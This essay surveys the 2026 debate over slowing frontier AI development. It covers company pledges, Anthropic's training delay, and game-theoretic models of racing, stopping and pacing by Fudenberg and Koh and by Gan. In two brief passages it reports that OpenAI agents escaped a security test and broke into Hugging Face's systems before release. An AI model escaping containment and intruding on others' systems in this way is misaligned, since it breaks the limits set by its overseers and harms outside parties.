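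At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would welcome a slower pace if others slowed too. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's pledge to slow or pause applied only if every rival did the same, so the company might never have to act on it.

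A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. This is good evidence that people inside the companies believe the race models' central assumption, but it doesn't show whether the companies would slow down without that pressure.

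OpenAI slowed part of its work on its own in August. In July, some of its AI agents had escaped a security test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then found early signs that its next model, Astra, could be exceptionally dangerous as a hacking tool, and that it temporarily slowed scaling and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Siegler noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic had both been holding models back without a formal agreement. He also mentions less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to control spending before selling shares.

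OpenAI stayed in the race despite the delay, and by September Astra shared first place on one index. The company's own compute figures suggested that it could also work on other AI models in the meantime. A race model that gives each developer only one project would therefore overstate the slowdown.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

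Altman agreed and promised the same access, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. But they didn't all mean the same thing. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse by customers but does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company. If the model can still help with research, it may also speed up the race out of public view.

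Governments were less receptive. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, argued instead for a negotiated freeze with China. Amodei would accept an agreement with China only if it was verifiable beyond doubt or so limited that cheating would not pose a mortal military danger.

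Four customers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development, as NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports. A court might find the motives hard to separate, because a joint slowdown can serve both safety and profit. In the memoryless race example, two rivals would both gain by agreeing to work at less than half their speed, even though there was no danger.

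The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September, and Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his evaluators. Developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, then Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 by 7 October, the day OpenAI began introducing a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that the first week of October "did not look like a pause". But these models must have been in preparation before September, so their release dates are a poor test of whether research slowed.

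Delays to training are a better test. Lotz (2026) reported one on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said they would make up for some of the lost time. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans.

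At the usual rate of progress, models gain about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, which is twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Six weeks is also nearly as long as a leading model typically holds first place. Anthropic could therefore lose first place because of the delay, even though it is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

The delay is weak evidence about which game the companies are playing. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, a company would never accept such a delay alone, but the reasons for this one included protecting the model from theft, which also protects Anthropic's business, so it wasn't necessarily restraint towards others. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without assurance that the others won't take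 advantage. That description fits a coordination game at least as well. To tell the two games apart, we would have to see what a company does when it is confident that its rivals have stopped, and no company has yet been in that position.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough to resume. The critic still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already told investors in October about one of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, but the company largely decides which projects count as capabilities and which as safety.

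### Who a freeze would protect

Smaller companies object that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever had the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantages of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Amodei gave such critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

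The objection is sound if every developer has to stop. The record since 2024 suggests that leaders normally lose first place within months, and a freeze would prevent that. But a rule that binds only the most capable developers would help the others catch up. If the leaders improved at half speed and Bellamy's institute kept improving by the usual 14 points a year, the institute would catch up in about a year.

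The same arithmetic explains much of the worry about China. Moonshot was 4.4 months behind in August, and if American leaders slowed to half speed while it continued at full speed, it would catch them in about nine months. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and making American models harder to copy, which would slow the followers as well. His plan therefore depends on the export controls working about as well as the pacing does.

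## July to September 2026: models in which developers can stop or slow

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, wrote two papers in 2026 about developers that watch each other and decide when to hold back. Both papers were prompted by AI executives saying they would slow down if their rivals did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, the only way a developer can hold back is to stop for good, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, it can change its speed at any time.

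### When to stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two developers advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and one that has stopped can't start again. Each earns a stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either keeps going, a disaster that would permanently end both streams has a hazard rate that depends only on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they go on earning from what they have built. The danger's disappearance would make sense if disaster struck when the technology crossed some unknown threshold.

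Suppose a developer earns *π* a year, its rival has already stopped, and the discount rate is *r*. Stopping now is worth *π*/*r*. If the developer continues for a short time *h* instead, it earns *πh* in the meantime and its yearly profit rises by *π*′*h*, but with a hazard rate of *λ* it has a chance *λh* of losing everything. Leaving out the tiny terms in *h*², this is worth:

*π*/*r* + (*h*/*r*)(*π*′ − *λπ*)

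The developer should therefore continue while *π*′/*π*, the proportional gain in profit from further progress, is greater than the hazard *λ*, and stop when it has fallen to *λ*. The discount rate does not affect the stopping point because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future stream of profit.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces this proportional gain, so the gain is smallest when the rival is still at the start. Applying the stopping rule to that case gives what they call the monopolist's stopping point. The technology always gets at least that far, because the last developer to stop has at least as much to gain as the monopolist. The two developers won't stop together any earlier either, because each would do better to let the other stop and carry on alone for a while.

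The upper bound is the point at which a developer would stop if it assumed that a rival level with it would stay there. This assumption is overoptimistic because the rival is moving too. Neither developer goes past the bound. Suppose the technology has reached it and B has already stopped, there or earlier. A's proportional gain from continuing is now no greater than the hazard, so A stops as well. Next suppose both are still going at the bound. If A stops, B will see it and stop immediately for the same reason, so A can end the danger by stopping. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stays where it is, and even then further progress isn't worth the danger. B may also advance, which would cut A's profit and may prolong the danger. So A stops. The argument extends to any number of developers, because each one that stops at the bound knows that the rest will follow.

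This race has no finishing line, but the modeller can reason backwards from the ceiling instead.

One of the paper's examples shows how much danger the ceiling allows. A developer's profit is its market share times a prize that grows at 30% a year with its own progress. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and itself grows at 40% a year. How far the developers go depends on how much market share a lead brings:

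| Market share of a developer one year ahead | Lower bound | Chance of disaster by then | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 22% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 62% | 2.0 years | 45% | 2.5 years | 58% |
| 73% | 1.9 years | 44% | 3.5 years | 78% |

If the two developers could agree on a common stopping date, they would choose one year in every row, because neither can take market share from the other if they stop together. In the last row, rivalry could raise the chance of disaster from 22% to 78%, even though both developers are rational and observe each other perfectly. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both continue to the upper bound as long as a one-year lead is worth less than about 86% of the market. When a lead is worth more than that, one developer stops early and accepts second place. The other then has less to gain from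 continuing, so it stops sooner too.

In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh also work out a case in which better technology lowers production costs. The bounds there are much closer together, at 0.51 and 0.59. A larger market makes these firms stop earlier, because they already earn high margins and a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to their profit.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. In an extension, the hazard stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped, so stopping prevents only further increases. The developer then compares its proportional gain with *λ*′/(*r* + *λ*), where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. With a 10% discount rate, this ratio is always below 40% in the market-share example, while level developers gain 55% or 80% a year in the lower two rows, so the upper bound disappears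 in both rows. A company therefore has much less reason to stop building if the danger comes from models it has already built.

### Each would rather stop second

In the 1983 race model, late information keeps a follower in contention because the leader can't respond in time. In *Racing to Ruin*, late information weakens the reason to stop, because a developer that stops loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime.

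Fudenberg and Koh's main example has rates that can be read as yearly. A developer's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so disaster comes after one year on average if anyone keeps going. Since the hazard exceeds the proportional gain from the outset, the ceiling is at the starting point, and with immediate detection both stop at once. Each place is then worth ten years of current profit. If both race forever, it is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18 years. The values for stopping alone depend on how long a stop takes to detect:

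| Average time to detect a stop | Stopping first | Stopping second | Both racing forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 | 1.18 |
| 5 weeks | 8.90 | 9.53 | 1.18 |

In this model, stopping second is always worth more than stopping first. The developer that stops second continues after its rival has stopped, then stops when the news arrives.

If detection takes longer than 15 years on average, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so an endless race, in which disaster is certain, is an equilibrium. Fifteen years is very long for a race with a disaster due after one year, and delays of a few months would be far too short to sustain an endless race in this example.

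With faster detection, the developers always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first, which economists call a war of attrition. It can't last long when detection is fast. With a five-week detection delay, stopping second is worth 0.63 years of profit more than stopping first, and each further month of racing costs each developer about that much. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the distance by which developers overshoot the ceiling is, on average, at most roughly proportional to the delay.

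### A rival that might never stop

A developer may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is rational and so willing to stop. To end the race, one of two rational developers could stop first and hope that the other follows, or both could stop on a date that each expects the other to keep.

Call the value of an endless race *R*, of both stopping *B*, of stopping first *F*, and of stopping second *S*. Let *A* be the value of stopping alone while the rival races on until disaster, which is 0.74 years of profit in the example. Stopping first is better than racing forever if:

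*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (*R* − *A*)/(*F* − *R*)

A developer on its way to an expected stopping date has a different temptation, which is to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. Keeping to the date is better than waiting if:

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ (*R* − *A*)/(*B* − *S*)

With a two-year average delay, *F* is 3.24 and *S* is 5.45, so the expected date holds if *p* is at least 9%, and a developer does better by stopping first if *p* is at least 17%. When trust is below 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational developers stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops. Above 17%, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium between rational developers, though by bad luck they may still fail to stop, because each may be waiting for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of this falls with the square of the odds that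 the rival is willing to stop. At even odds, it is at most about 4% in this example.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting for proof more attractive, because the proof comes sooner, and this can destroy an agreement on a date. Suppose there is a one-in-twelve chance that the rival is willing to stop:

| Average time to detect a stop | Race forever | Both stop on the expected date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first |
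|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.89 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 5 months | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.23 |

If it takes three years to verify that a developer has stopped, each developer does better by stopping on the agreed date than by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so an agreement to stop can hold. If it takes one year, each does better by waiting, and stopping first is still not worth the risk. Neither developer stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes five months, stopping first is better than racing forever, so one developer can stop and the other can follow. Improving monitoring from poor to mediocre could therefore make matters worse, at least when the developers barely trust each other.

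These trust levels are low because racing is so disastrous in this example. Even with instant detection, stopping first requires about a 5% chance that the rival is willing to stop too. Stopping takes more trust when the technology is less dangerous, so the required chance rises to 13% if the hazard rate is 0.6 a year instead of 1.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each developer can choose any speed from zero to full at every moment, and can resume after a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard rate that may rise with the distance. If the developers pause, this danger remains until the threshold catches up with the more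 advanced developer.

A developer with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profit at a rate of e^(*αA* − *βB*). When the developer advances at full speed, its profit grows at a rate of *α*, and when its rival does, its profit shrinks at a rate of *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both developers' profits rise when they advance together. The developers spend nothing on development, and a disaster ends all profits.

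*Cooperating against Catastrophe* compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, developers that are level race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. If they have overshot it slightly, they pause until it catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. When one developer is ahead, the follower always races, and the leader either races forever or races to a point of its choice and then holds back until the follower draws level.

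The hazard can vary during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. In one illustration, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 percentage points with each year's worth of full-speed progress above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 9% a year.

Which pattern can last depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs:

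(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

When both developers slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of yearly profit growth. This is the lower cutoff for the hazard. If the hazard is smaller, racing gives a higher payoff than pacing. A developer can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed whatever its rival does, so nothing can persuade it to pace forever. A leader that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress keeps cutting into its profit. If the hazard is above this upper cutoff, a leader would slow down even if it knew its rival never would. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

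To put numbers on this, let *α* be 20% a year, *β* 10%, the discount rate 30% and *g* one half. (These are the rates from the same illustration, rescaled to read as yearly ones.) The cutoffs are then 5% and 10%. With a constant hazard above the threshold, the values at the threshold, in years of current profit, are:

| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces while its rival races | Pattern in equilibrium |
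|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.00 | 4.35 | 3.33 | Racing |
| 7.5% | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.33 | Either |
| 12% | 4.00 | 3.13 | 3.33 | Pacing |

Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 4 years of profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1 + *λ*). The fourth column applies to a leader so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

In the terms of RAND's report on the prisoner's dilemma, the middle row is a coordination game. The top row isn't a dilemma for the developers, because both prefer the race. People outside the companies might see it differently, since the developers count a disaster only as lost profit.

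A threat to race forever if the other developer ever speeds up can sustain permanent pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. That condition is the lower cutoff again, so the threat doesn't widen the conditions for pacing in this middle range. Rasmusen had warned that threats can support almost any behaviour in an endless rivalry, but here their effect is limited because each developer can secure the racing payoff on its own. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the developers discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only possible outcome from a tie at the threshold. The 30% discount rate in this example isn't quite high enough for that proof to apply.

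Both cutoffs fall when safety progresses faster and rise when profits grow faster. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, a hazard of 2% a year is enough to rule out the racing pattern. If racing together made both developers' profits grow by 50% a year and safety advanced at half speed, pacing would require an effective hazard of at least 25% a year (and the discount rate would have to exceed 50% to keep the value of future profits finite). In an industry growing that fast, according to this model, developers who put the yearly danger at a few per cent would race even if each could see everything the other did.

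### The leader slows and the follower doesn't

In the step races of the 1980s, the follower reduced its effort because catching up would win it little, and leads tended to grow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always goes at full speed and only the leader may pause. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a follower that slowed down would lose profit without making anyone safer. If the leader holds back, the gap closes. Doraszelski's model also produces catch-up behaviour, but there the leader eases off because it can rely on its past research.

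Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects to happen once the follower catches up. With the 7.5% hazard, if a leader that is one year ahead and exactly at the threshold keeps pace with safety, the follower catches up in two years. Keeping pace is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the follower then does the same, but only 3.50 if the follower keeps racing. Racing immediately is worth 3.64. The leader therefore does better by slowing down in the equilibrium where the follower later keeps pace with safety, but not in the one where it keeps racing, even though the technology is the same in both.

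A bigger lead makes the leader less cooperative in this middle region. If it is more than about 1.3 years ahead, it races forever, even though the follower would be willing to pace after catching up. With a lead that size, it earns about 48% more than its rival, and it would have to give up that advantage long before it benefited from pacing together. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy also tied delays to being in the lead, but in this example a purely profit-driven company would slow down only if its lead were small. At a hazard of 12%, a leader at the threshold would slow down however far ahead it was.

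Developers that are level may also have gone too far to start pacing. At a 7.5% hazard, they wait up to ten months for safety if they are no more than about five months of full-speed progress above the threshold. If they are further above it, they race, because by waiting they would lose too much growth and stay in danger for too long. At a 12% hazard, they would wait up to 22 months.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can pace without making a binding promise, which the slowdown in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model requires. A leader can start racing again at any moment, and that possibility helps to keep the other developer pacing.

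### Models that rivals can't see

So far, each developer has seen the other's capability as it develops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model. Either of two developers that have been pacing together is then tempted to race in secret, because by the time its first faster model appears, it has a lead that its rival can never close. With safety moving at half speed, that lead is half the length of the delay.

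If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the example, the limits are:

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

When the delay is too long, both developers would still be better off pacing together, but each gains by racing in secret. Hidden models thus turn the coordination game into something like a prisoner's dilemma.

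Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about four months. In this example, a four-month delay raises the hazard needed for pacing from 5% to only 5.4%, so secrecy of that length would rarely decide the outcome. But the calculation assumes that a model neither earns money nor causes danger until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test before any release, and companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research. If secret progress makes further secret progress faster, a four-month delay could matter much more.

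Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could learn sooner that a rival has sped up if they let outside evaluators track their internal work, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in September. Earlier news makes pacing easier to sustain in their model because the delay rewards cheating. This is compatible with *Racing to Ruin*, in which earlier news could destroy an agreement. The delayed news in that model is that a rival has stopped, and developers have a reason to wait for proof of it. If developers also doubted each other's willingness to stop, an evaluator who quickly reported both kinds of news could have both effects.

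### Changing the assumptions

Neither paper includes development costs, which were central to the patent-race models. In the pacing example, suppose that full speed costs a developer 20% of its profit and half speed costs 10%. The lower cutoff then falls from 5% to about 2.2%, because slowing down saves money as well as reducing danger. AI developers may save less than their spending suggests, because slowing down wouldn't cancel payments they have already committed to make for chips and data centres.

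The safety threshold also moves at the same speed whatever the developers do. But developers carry out much of the safety research, and Anthropic moved engineers from capabilities to safety during its training delay. If pacing let safety advance at 60% of full speed instead of 50%, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 4%. But if Amodei was right that researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of 2023, slower development that year would have slowed safety research too. If pacing cut the speed of safety to 40%, the cutoff would rise to 6%. A developer that pays for safety research also shares the benefit with its rival, so each might leave the work to the other. That problem can't arise in a model where safety advances by itself.

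Most of the results assume that the two developers have identical payoffs. Only proportional gains enter the decision, so a difference in size alone doesn't matter, but a difference in those gains does. If one developer's own progress raised its profit by 30% a year instead of 20%, its lower cutoff would be 10%. At a 7.5% hazard, it would race, and the other's best response would be to race as well. Disagreement about the danger has a similar effect, because a developer that puts the hazard at 3% acts on that estimate. Whether pacing is possible therefore depends on the developer with the most to gain or the least fear, much as it depended on the most eager player in Polborn's 2025 model.

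Modelling only two developers probably makes restraint look easier than it is. The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more developers, and also if each active developer adds to the danger. But stopping first requires more trust when there are more rivals. With one rival and a two-year detection delay, it required a 17% chance that the rival would follow. If a single holdout is enough to maintain the danger, all the rivals must be willing to stop. With the other values unchanged, the required chance that each rival is willing rises to roughly 42% with two rivals and 65% with four. In Gan's model too, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

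According to Lawfare, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers who can see each other perfectly need none of these arrangements, because each infers from the payoffs what the other will do. Real companies would have to discuss a pause, and Lawfare warns that the resulting agreement might violate antitrust law.

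## November 2026: an estimate of how much competition adds to speed

Fudenberg and Koh's models show when rivals will hold back, but not how much competition speeds them up. Gan estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three competing developers take 18 months to get from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months if they followed a common rule that served their joint interest. Gan chose the 18-month figure in advance and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model's inputs.

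### The value of a month

Each developer chooses what share *x* of its compute to spend on capability research, and keeps to it throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. Compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Better models also speed up research. Under these assumptions, the number of months to the finish, *T*, satisfies:

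2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)

A developer with a research share of 50% finishes in 18 months. Halving the share to 25% delays the finish by only 4.1 months, to 22.1 months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

In Gan's model, danger comes both from using a powerful AI system and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay allows more time for this research but also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist.

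Adding up the hazard rate over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%. Starting from full speed, a month of delay lowers *H* by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, here about 8.3%, the value of a month, *V*. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Further delay is worth less because less danger remains.

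### What a developer loses by waiting

In the model, a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each developer is worth 1 and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much timing matters. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a developer that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins 55% of the time. A small lead therefore has little effect on who wins, unlike in the preemption models.

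If one of three evenly matched developers waits an extra month, its chance of the prize falls by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 1.67 percentage points. That lowers its expected value by 0.05, which is 2.5% of the original 2 (1 for the company plus a one-in-three chance of 3). Discounting takes off another 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%. The developer gets only a third of *V* in return, because only a third of the danger comes from its own system, so it will wait only if *V* is at least 8.25%.

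The same reasoning works for *N* developers. Let *r* be the discount rate and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half in this example. A developer stops slowing down when the benefit of another month equals its cost:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

For three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Of this, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.25 from discounting, and 0.50 from the hazard externality, which arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

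A common rule delays every developer equally, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and it takes all of the danger into account. Under such a rule, the developers would accept another month of delay as long as *V* was above *r*, which is 0.25%. A racing developer requires 33 times as much safety to accept the same delay.

### Two forces that multiply each other

Gan also removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time. The "required value" in the table is the right-hand side of the condition in each case. The 37 months comes from the formula for *T*.

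| Case | Required value of a month | Research share | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Going from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it is done first, but only 39% of the reduction if the hazard externality is removed first. The average of the two shares is 65%.

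The order matters because the two forces multiply. Because of the contest, a month of delay lowers a developer's expected value by 2.5%. If the developer counted all the danger from its own system, a 2.5% reduction in hazard would offset that loss. Because it counts only a third of the danger, the reduction has to be 7.5%. Quoting the 91% alone as the contest's share of the danger would therefore be misleading.

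Under the common rule, developers give research only 0.06% of their compute, which is close to a halt. They still finish within six years because their compute keeps doubling, reaching about 2,900 times its starting level. By the end, research gets more than three times as much compute as the racing developers gave it at the start. Companies probably would not keep buying chips at that rate while using so few of them for research.

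The developers also lose little by waiting in this model, because Gan leaves out what they earn from customers along the way. Finishing 51 months later reduces their value by only about 12%, through discounting. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, slower progress immediately reduces a developer's profit. A common rule that included this lost profit would probably allow a faster pace, so the direction of Gan's result is more credible than the figure of 69 months.

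### A fitted contest

The 18 months and the 75% come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". The 50% research share is Gan's own assumption. Gan fits the size of the contest effect to these figures rather than measuring it. At a 50% share *V* is 8.25%, and discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so Gan sets *κ* to make the contest supply the other 7.5%. That 7.5% would also include anything else that makes companies hurry, such as the wish for revenue this year.

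The research share is at least roughly realistic. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares it with outside estimates. By those estimates, OpenAI devoted about three-quarters of its compute spending to research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic devoted about 60% in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use. These figures don't show why companies spend this much on research.

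The assumed chance of catastrophe matters more. If it is 25% at full speed instead of 75%, the value of a month at a 50% research share falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. In that case, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, and 20% if it is removed second.

If the danger is below about 11.8%, the developers would spend at least half their compute on research even without a contest. Each ignores two-thirds of the danger, and the remaining third is too small to outweigh discounting. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10% for the danger, although the survey questions don't assume a full-speed race. If company leaders hold similar views, the model can explain their pace without a prize for arriving first. The contest has a large effect only if developers believe the danger is very high and race anyway.

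The fit also fails if the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months. Packing the same total danger into a shorter period makes each month with a powerful model more dangerous, so slowing down adds more exposure. With a nine-month race, no value of *κ* makes 50% the best choice for a developer whose rivals spend 50% on research. It would do better either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. If *κ* stays at 0.075, all three developers go as fast as possible and finish in seven months. This matters for the estimate because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months.

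### More developers

If the prize stays at three times the value of a company without it, adding developers has this effect:

| Developers | Required value of a month | Research share | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |

With more rivals, each developer has more companies to take the prize from and counts a smaller share of the danger. With four or more, developers in the model divide all their compute between safety and research, leaving none to serve customers. A real company could hardly afford that, and this result, too, comes from leaving revenue out of the model.

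These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many developers it has. If each additional developer adds its own danger, the required value is highest with three developers, at 8.3%, and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each developer may slow down a little as others join, but in Gan's calculations the overall danger still rises because there are more developers. Each new developer in this model brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms.

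### When only one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three developers cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the restrained developer's own system, since the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals hadn't slowed.

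Restraint is also expensive for the developer that tries it. These are each company's expected payoffs, in the same units as before:

| | Restrained developer | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One slows to 0.06% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three slow to 0.06% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The restrained developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. The rivals benefit from both the lower danger and the weaker competition. All three would do much better under a common rule, but as in the memoryless race, they wouldn't follow it without enforcement.

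A small cut in speed by one developer can even make its rivals speed up, depending on the number of developers and how large the prize is relative to a company's value without it. With two developers, the rival always slows down a little. With four, the rivals speed up unless the prize is worth more than eight times as much as a company without it. Three developers and a prize of 3 are exactly at the boundary, so a very small cut has almost no effect on the rivals.

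### Publishing results, and auditing safety

Gan finds that developers would also slow to the common rule's pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would then advance together, and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would move every system forward, and the danger it added would rise in proportion to the time it saved. Each developer would therefore make the same trade-off between danger and time as under a common rule, and stop where *V* equals *r*. The expectation of an immediate leak slowed the two-step race for a similar reason.

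Publication would be less effective in practice than in this model, because any delay before publishing gives the developer a head start and companies can keep some of their research private. The model also leaves out the help that published findings would give foreign rivals.

Requiring more safety research makes the race less dangerous, but developers speed up because there is less danger left for delay to remove. If every developer had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. The developers would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, again leaving nothing for customers. Under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe with the same safety share would be 4%. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If developers learned 25% more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%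 at an unchanged pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66%.

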